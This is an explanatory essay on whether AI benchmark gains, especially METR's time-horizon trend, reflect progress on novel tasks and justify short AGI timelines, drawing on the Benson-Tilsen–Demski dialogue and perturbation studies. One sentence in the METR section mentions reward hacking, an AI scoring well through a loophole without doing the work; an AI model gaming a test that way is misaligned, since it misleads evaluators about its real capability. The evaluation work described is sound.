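# Does AI progress on benchmarks extend to novel tasks, and would that justify extrapolating it?

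## The argument for short timelines and its unstated premise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called "timelines", and a short timeline is one in which AGI is likely within about five years. The case for short timelines rests mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human writing, then train it further on answers that people have rated or that a computer can check. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, short timelines spread in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released the first models that reason through a problem in writing before answering. They drew scepticism later in 2025 and regained support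 in early 2026.

Many arguments for short timelines assume that AI has been succeeding at ever more novel and creative tasks and will go on doing so. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from 2025 with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, tried to get that assumption into the open. Benson-Tilsen had often asked people with short timelines to spell out their reasoning and had mostly failed to get an answer, so he wrote down what he thought they were saying:

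1. AI systems are newly performing lots of tasks.
2. Perhaps they currently do much worse on truly novel or truly creative tasks.
3. Research now under way will very soon produce systems that succeed on truly novel tasks as well, by induction on the regularity in step 1.

Induction means inferring from cases already observed to cases not yet observed.

### The missing premise

Benson-Tilsen calls this an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise unstated. "Socrates is human, so Socrates will die" is a harmless example, because everyone can supply the missing premise. The missing premise in the argument about AI is harder to identify. Step 2 allows that the tasks AI has mastered may differ in kind from those it has not, and if they do, a long list of mastered tasks is not by itself a reason to expect AI to master the others. Benson-Tilsen was unsure what premise people were relying on and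 suspected that it varied from person to person, but he offered three candidates.

One candidate premise is that success has already been spreading to relatively more novel and creative tasks and will continue to spread. This is the only candidate that makes step 3 a real induction. He responded to it by asking, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" and added that "obviously" would not be an acceptable answer.

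Another premise is that AI need not be creative, so long as it speeds up the human researchers who will then invent creative AI. This version of the argument depends on the pace of research rather than on a trend in novelty. *AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecasting scenario that persuaded Demski, relies on a similar idea that language models can lag in many areas if they keep improving at the skills that matter for AI research, because the other skills can catch up later. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, tracks a milestone that fits this premise well, the "Automated Coder", which exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. A company could reach it with AI that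 had never had a new idea, so using the milestone to forecast AGI requires a further claim about what limits AI research.

The last candidate is that current AI is already fully creative, which contradicts step 2. Benson-Tilsen suspected that many confident forecasters believe something close to this, that there is no real difference between novel tasks and other tasks. He did not attribute this belief to Demski.

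Demski's own answer drew on the first two premises. He thought current models are "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative", and expected their creativity to grow, for technical reasons involving model size and training methods. He also held that an explosive speed-up of AI research within five years does not centrally require this kind of creativity. Benson-Tilsen replied that people with ten times the spare time would not find the ideas AGI still needs ten times faster, and he doubted that automation would more than double the pace of the research that matters. Demski eventually conceded that if current models have no creativity at all, then, on some definitions of the word, the wave of AI-driven innovation he expects is not coming either. The second premise may therefore rely partly on the first, so the argument depends heavily on whether AI has been getting better at novel tasks.

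### The odds each man gives

The dialogue contains several different figures for Demski, and they attach to different events.

| Whose estimate | Event | Probability | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski | Rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 | about 50% | Benson-Tilsen's opening account of Demski's view |
| Demski | AGI by 2030 | 60% | Benson-Tilsen's later questions |
| Demski | An intelligence explosion before 2030 | "something like 30%" | Demski's considered reply, near the end |
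| Benson-Tilsen | AGI by 2030 from the current work of OpenAI and similar companies | under 4%, over 0.1% | his replies |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI by 2030 | about 0.5–1% | comments below the dialogue |

Demski described the 30% as a drop from his earlier 50%. In the comments he listed 60%, 50% and 30% as numbers he had stated during the debate, so the 60% was not simply a misquotation. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen gave a 3–10% chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years and a median of roughly 2075. He warned that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take.

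Benson-Tilsen and Demski also use "AGI" differently. In the essay, Benson-Tilsen means something that affects the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful artefacts. Demski prefers to call today's fairly general systems AGI and to reserve "artificial superintelligence" for dangerous systems that outperform people at almost everything. Benson-Tilsen objected to that usage because half of their disagreement was about whether today's systems are general.

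Benson-Tilsen wanted an explanation for Demski's confidence. He wrote that he would still have disagreed with an estimate of 15%, but would not have found it so anomalous. The higher the estimate, the stronger the missing premise has to be. A weak reason to think that AI might keep making progress on novel tasks could support a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, but a 60% chance would require the premise to be close to established.

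### Benchmarks

The evidence for step 1 comes largely from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and over time. Some benchmarks are exams with known answers, while others require systems to write working code or solve visual puzzles.

Contamination and saturation are two common problems that make rising benchmark scores hard to interpret. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. A model that has already seen a question and its answer can score well from memory, and RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) raised this doubt about models' improving results on exams, including some with doctoral-level questions. Saturation occurs when scores are so close to a test's maximum that the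 test no longer distinguishes one system from another. Demski's example is HellaSwag, a test of everyday physical common sense. Language models lagged on it for a time but now get nearly everything right, so it can no longer measure further progress.

Benson-Tilsen's more general complaint is that benchmark tasks are usually short, easy to score and similar to one another, which he thinks makes them a poor sign of general intelligence. Demski responded that anyone who can point to a failure can build a test around it.

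### What counts as a novel task

Much of the disagreement about novelty comes from using one word for three different things.

A task can be new but of a familiar kind. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, but decades of similar problems have already been published. In 2025, AI models reached gold-medal level but all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. At the July 2026 contest, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

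A task can also be of an unfamiliar kind. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post from 2024, describes a classic puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks. Researchers disguised it by swapping the ordinary words for unrelated words or random strings, and the performance of even the largest models of the day dropped almost to nothing. The logic of the puzzle had not changed, but its resemblance to anything in the training data had. (The post also concedes that a person would find the fully disguised version nearly incomprehensible.)

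Finally, a task can be a problem that nobody has solved yet. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced in a note that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) reproduces the note, in which Knuth says he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

These do not form a ranking with open problems at the top. An open problem may be solvable by standard methods that nobody had tried, while a system that depends on the usual wording may fail on a disguised puzzle with a well-known answer. Demski points out that if "novel" means only that no one has written the answer down, a pocket calculator is creative whenever it multiplies two numbers that no one has multiplied before. A similar distinction came up in an earlier exchange, in which Demski asked whether language models had produced any new scientific insight.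 Cole Wyeth, a sceptic, predicted that they had not. He accepted that models solve problems they have never seen by standard methods, but denied that this amounts to novel research. Demski found it plausible, though not certain, that models had produced such an insight.

### Originary ideas

Benson-Tilsen is mainly interested in ideas rather than tasks. He calls an idea originary if the mind that has it arrived at it for itself, and non-originary if, for example, the mind copied it. An idea that is new to the world must be originary, since there was nobody to copy it from, but an originary idea can be a reinvention. A small child, he says, works out the concept of a chair largely independently and only afterwards attaches the word "chair" to it. In his view, whether AGI is near depends on AI's ability to arrive at ideas for itself, which language models mostly lack.

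The distinction is hard to apply to a machine. Demski cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which a model, trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski took this as a small sign of learning a concept by induction. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had attached a label to mental elements it already had, which he considers the unimportant part. Demski worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI cannot do yet.

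He has some grounds for the worry. A reader of the dialogue brought up AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic scorer keeps the good ones. It found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplication steps than any known method. Under Benson-Tilsen's definition, an idea that no human had should be originary, but he judged the result not very relevant because he expects such gains wherever a domain offers algebra to "chew through". These positions are consistent only if "idea" means a concept and not merely an answer. That distinction is defensible, and it means that solving an open problem, however hard, does not automatically count as evidence of the ability he has in mind.

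### What "in step" could mean

Even if everyone agreed on which tasks are novel, the claim that performance on them has risen in step with performance on familiar tasks could still mean several things.

The claim that progress extends to novel tasks could mean that AI improves at the same rate on novel and familiar tasks. One measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If the horizon grows from one hour to two to four on familiar tasks, and over the same period from 15 minutes to 30 to 60 on novel ones, it doubles at the same pace on both. But the gap between the two horizons grows from 45 minutes to three hours, so the claim has to specify whether progress is measured in doublings or in working time.

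Or it could mean that novel tasks always lag by the same number of years. Percentage scores can hide such a lag. Suppose familiar tasks score 10, 30, 70, 90 and 95 per cent in successive years, and novel tasks score 5, 10, 30, 70 and 90. From the second year on, novel tasks are one year behind, but the gap in percentage points goes from 5 to 20 to 40, then back to 20 and 5. Someone who measured only the first three years would conclude that AI was falling behind on novel tasks, or that it was catching up if they measured only the last three. Much of the apparent catching up occurs because scores on familiar tasks are close to 100 per cent and have little room to rise.

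The remaining possibility is that AI's lag on novel work grows over time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need little new ideation. If horizons grow more slowly on tasks that do need new ideas, the lag will grow even though AI is improving at both kinds of work. Forecasters could then no longer estimate when AI will master novel work by adding a fixed few years to the date it masters familiar work.

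### A question of fact and a question of logic

Tests can show whether AI has improved on novel tasks, and how fast, but whether that record would justify a forecast is a separate question of logic. Even perfect measurements of a child's steady growth over ten years would not justify extending the line to age forty. Someone could also expect AGI soon without believing in any trend on novel tasks, for example because they expect faster human research.

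The two men agreed on more of the facts than their probabilities suggest. In mid-2025 both thought that language models performed poorly on novel and creative tasks, that they needed far more data than people to learn the same thing, and that a person who knew as much as a model could do a great deal that the model could not. Demski based the first point on personal experience. A model could explain category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, without any flaw that he could find, and then make basic mistakes when he asked it to use the theory in a way that differed slightly from a textbook's. When he asked models to prove new theorems, they would typically assume what they were supposed to prove. He said he had not tried the category theory conversation with the newer reasoning models.

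That evidence was weak even at the time, and such observations go out of date quickly. Within months of publishing the 2024 post on disguised puzzles, its author added a note saying that a newer model, o1-preview, did much better on them and that this should count significantly in favour of general reasoning. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts three previously unsolved problems from well-known lists that mathematicians solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture.

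Benson-Tilsen had predicted, among other things, that in the next few years language models would probably not come up on their own with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, nor match their then-current performance with 300 times less training data. When a commenter pointed to open problems that AI had solved and asked whether this had changed his mind, he answered "Very little / hard to evaluate", because proving something new is a much broader category than originating a concept. He wrote that he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians took concepts straight from a model's reasoning and built theory on them, though he allowed that even this might turn out to need less general intelligence than it seems to.

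## What benchmark trends measure

The best-known benchmark trend in AI is the 50% time horizon tracked by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week for leading models in late 2026. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, but argues that it supports almost no such extrapolation.

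### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The tasks range from looking up a fact to writing a working function or training a classifier, and the longest take a professional about 30 hours.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that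 METR could not get usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR runs each AI on each task, usually six times. Reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score through a loophole without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to human time. If p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes, the formula is:

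log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, α reflects how able the AI is, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the human time doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the log odds are zero, so it equals 2 to the power α/β.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Suppose for illustration that β is 0.6. Then α must be 1.2, and the formula gives GPT-4 a 77% chance of completing a one-minute task, 50% for a four-minute task and 23% for a 16-minute task. Its 80% horizon would be about 48 seconds.

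A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, though it is often misread as how long the AI works. METR finds that AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a four-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

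Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of AI-task pairs, every run had the same outcome. If the formula included every factor that mattered and the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Whether an AI can do a task therefore depends heavily on something besides the task's length, and the formula has no term for it.

### The trend up to November 2026

METR published its first estimates in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Both versions found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

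In early 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models released since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89, so forecasts depend heavily on the starting year chosen for the trend.

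The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizon. On METR's new task suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise.

The table gives METR's estimates on the 1.1 suite. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are as cited in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

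| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
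| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the suite was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. METR needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times for the longest tasks are also weakly supported, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and used estimates for the others. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

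A few tasks can shift an estimate even in the middle of the range. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet had a fitted horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range, which held only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

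METR replaced the suite again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The acceleration that Lee doubted in April has held up on the new tasks.

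The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. This difference is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks.

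The 50% threshold is a convention, and a stricter one gives much shorter horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on the original suite, the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a test with such a low bar does not address reliability at all. METR answers that horizons at 80% have grown at a very similar rate. That addresses a concern about the trend, but the 80% horizon is still the more relevant figure for an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time.

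### Equal steps on the chart are not always equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks and 26 AIs with item-response theory, a statistical method examiners use to estimate each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability from the same set of answers. To relate human time to difficulty for AIs, they replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could bend but never slope downwards.

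The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian held back groups of tasks and predicted the results on them, their curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures they used.

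This hardly affects the recent part of the trend. The largest corrections apply to AIs from GPT-4's era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, but they warn that if METR keeps adding longer tasks, difficulty could flatten or steepen again, and the present data do not show where.

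Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore record general ability at software tasks well, but express it in human times that are only roughly right.

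Gregory Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that a higher score is a reason to think one model is better than another, but does not measure how much better, because a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. If he is right, benchmark data alone cannot establish how fast AI is progressing. METR uses human time to try to avoid this problem, but the flat stretch shows that it has only partly succeeded.

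### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian give a checklist for time horizons and similar measures:

1. Are the tasks representative of real ones, so that solving them means the AI is capable in the intended sense?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability enough to predict who solves what?
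3. Does "human time" have an objective meaning that is the same across tasks, and have the testers measured it well?
4. Does human time predict whether AIs succeed?
5. Does a given increase in human time mean the same thing at every point on the scale?

They assume that the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes and test only questions 4 and 5. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts AI success well overall, but it fails questions 4 and 5 in the flat stretch.

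Outside software, the link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it is sometimes much weaker, and Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases. Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR looked at other domains in 2025 and found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. They doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. In 2026, Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An AI that can do a 16-hour programming task may therefore fail at a ten-minute task of another kind.

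METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in most of the other domains it examined, though from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### How quickly a hard exam becomes easy

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts from more than 100 fields because AI was already scoring near the maximum on earlier exams. In the paper that introduced it in early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put leading systems at about 25% in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the conditions differed, but tools alone are unlikely to explain the 66-point rise since early 2025.

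Scores also depend on inference compute, the computing power that testers let a model use while it works on a problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Testers usually allow about 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 5 million and let models resubmit answers, the average score rose by about 12 percentage points. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, also added about 12 points, though they used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test whose usual budget is already large, the gain was 0.3 points.

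They then asked whether newer models were solving new tasks or only solving the old ones with fewer tokens. They counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which covered software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and general expert knowledge. On FrontierMath, the cybersecurity tasks and a test of command-line work, the gains were largest on the harder tasks. Reductions in token use were less consistent.

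This is good evidence that AI can do a wider range of things than before, and that tests with small budgets increasingly understate what the newest models can do. It is weaker evidence about progress on novel tasks. McFadyen and colleagues classed a task as hard if the typical model in their sample rarely solved it. Part of the result follows from that definition, since a task that only the newest models can solve will be classed as hard. The definition also doesn't distinguish tasks that are hard because they are long from tasks that are hard because they are obscure or of an unfamiliar kind.

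### Graded tests and real work

Critics object that benchmark tasks are unusually tidy, and METR's own researchers make much the same point. Witkin recounts that they list several ways their tasks differ from real ones: a program scores them, no other people or AIs are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR also advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

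The tidiness of benchmark tasks inflates the results. AIs did worse on METR's messier tasks, and in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. SWE-bench, which asks AIs to fix real problems in public software projects, shows a similar gap. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, because the code quality was poor or the changes broke the project's conventions. Failing for these reasons doesn't show that an AI can't solve new kinds of problems, so this gap is a reason to discount the level of the scores but is little evidence about novel tasks.

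Evidence from ordinary work has begun to appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 46% rate implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while METR's tests at the time gave about a working week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these prove METR's chart is badly misleading about both the current state of AI and its rate of growth.

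Naam's case is stronger on the current level of performance than on its growth. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the time horizon on this work more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam finds that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October. The horizon on real research work is therefore far shorter than on the benchmark, but whether the gap is growing depends on how reliable the AI has to be.

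OpenAI's figures also differ widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. None of these tasks is obviously more novel than the others, which suggests that AI performance can vary for reasons unrelated to novelty.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the AIs were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Designing a useful evaluation probably requires a new idea, while scoring an argument mostly requires good judgement about someone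 else's idea. The AIs' poor results on both tasks suggest that they may lack judgement, or training in it, as much as originality.

Another METR experiment avoided vague grading by using a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AIs up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training further. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimates that a 1% gain takes human contributors roughly 16 hours of work. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AIs' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original.

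Every result in this contest is measured by time, so vague goals and overly strict reviewers cannot explain the AIs' modest gains. The competitors had already made the obvious improvements, so further gains required ideas that nobody had tried. The better of the six AIs found only a few. The contest comes closer to measuring novel work than anything in the main time-horizon suite, but it covers one problem, and stronger models have since come out.

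### When many benchmarks rise together

Defenders of benchmark trends can reasonably answer complaints about any single test by pointing out that scores on very different tests have risen at the same time. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 leading systems went from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. If developers had only tuned their models to one test, scores on the others should not have risen.

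The Epoch Capabilities Index quantifies this observation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, using a method similar to Nguyen and Fithian's. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that an index point has no meaning outside the index, whereas anyone can picture an hour of work.

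The index and the time horizon can give different impressions of the same model. Mythos Preview alarmed many people when it appeared on METR's chart, but Marcus notes that it was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. But METR later found that scores for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

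The reply answers the charge that progress is an artefact of one badly designed test, but it is less convincing against the charge that the tests share a bias, because averaging many benchmarks does not remove a fault they all have. Most of them pose questions with definite answers, and developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check. Bengio and colleagues describe the gains of 2025 as striking in the domains where answers are easy to verify. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models became more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria instead of a single right answer. That result is consistent with a shared bias, though a single exception is weak evidence.

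### Length, difficulty and novelty

None of these measures sorts tasks by how novel they are. Kwa and colleagues describe 66 of their short tasks as "novel", but they mean that they wrote the tasks themselves, so the tasks were new to the models but not necessarily of an unfamiliar kind.

Neither the length of a task nor its difficulty is a reliable measure of how novel it is. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault. This requires persistence and a good memory for what has already failed, but an AI might manage it using only techniques it has met thousands of times. The blocks puzzle in disguised wording, which the models of 2024 failed to solve, was short but thoroughly unfamiliar. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard for people because hardly anyone has studied the subject, which is less of an obstacle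 for a system trained on most of what has been published.

Longer tasks might still tend to contain more points where the standard approach fails and the worker has to invent another. If so, a growing horizon would be some indirect evidence that models are becoming more inventive. The strength of that evidence would depend on how often such points occur in METR's tasks, which the horizon does not measure.

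The formula itself shows how much could remain hidden. Suppose that researchers rated each task as familiar (n = 0) or unfamiliar (n = 1) and added a term for it:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t − γ · n

The new number γ is the penalty for unfamiliarity. An AI's horizon on unfamiliar tasks is its horizon on familiar ones divided by 2^(γ/β). If β is 0.6 and γ is 1.2, the divisor is 4. If γ and β stay the same from one generation of models to the next, both horizons double at the same pace. But if γ rises as fast as α, the horizon on unfamiliar tasks does not grow. A suite of almost entirely familiar tasks would produce the same steep curve in either case. To estimate γ, researchers need pairs of tasks that match in length and complexity but differ in familiarity.

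## Experiments that make familiar tasks unfamiliar

Since 2023, researchers have built many of the matched pairs needed to estimate that penalty. They take a task that models already do well, change whatever a model could have memorised, keep the reasoning the same, and compare scores on the two versions. If a model gets 90% of the original questions right and 70% of the altered ones, the 20-point drop estimates how much its success depended on familiarity. The disguised blocks puzzle was one such experiment.

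The estimate is only as good as the claim that the altered task is no harder. Most people add more slowly in base nine than in base ten, so a model that slips in base nine may only be failing in an ordinary human way. A fairer measure would subtract the human drop:

penalty = (AI on original − AI on altered) − (people on original − people on altered)

Few of these studies test people, so the drops they report may overstate how much AI in particular depends on familiarity.

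*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) established the approach that later experiments followed. It changed a convention behind each of 11 tasks, so that models had to add in base nine, read Python code in which list positions are numbered from one instead of zero, or follow chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and its contemporaries usually did better than guessing under the new rules, but consistently worse than under the normal ones. Those models are long out of date. The best later evidence on changed rules comes from tests in obscure programming languages, while most other later work has altered school mathematics problems.

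### School mathematics with the details changed

GSM8K is a popular public set of 8,500 school-level word problems, so contamination was an obvious worry. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set, GSM1k, to match the original on features such as the number of steps and how often people get the answers right. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop, so newer models had little room to narrow the gap between the two sets.

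GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, drew a much stronger conclusion from a similar design. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. The team tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the new versions, and inferred that language models lack genuine logical reasoning. In a harsher variant, adding one irrelevant clause to each problem cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which cites the original work.

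The main result has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight (anyone can download them). Because 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests, the researchers used a statistical model that gives each source problem its own difficulty. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and correcting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the prompt, five of the eight models no longer showed a significant change under any of the four new formats.

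The retest used 100 source problems, so it could easily have missed a small drop, and it left out OpenAI's models and the irrelevant-clause variant. Still, it undermines the claim about language models in general. If a model's difficulty with altered problems disappears when the examples are worded differently or the numbers are smaller, the cause probably wasn't an inability to reason.

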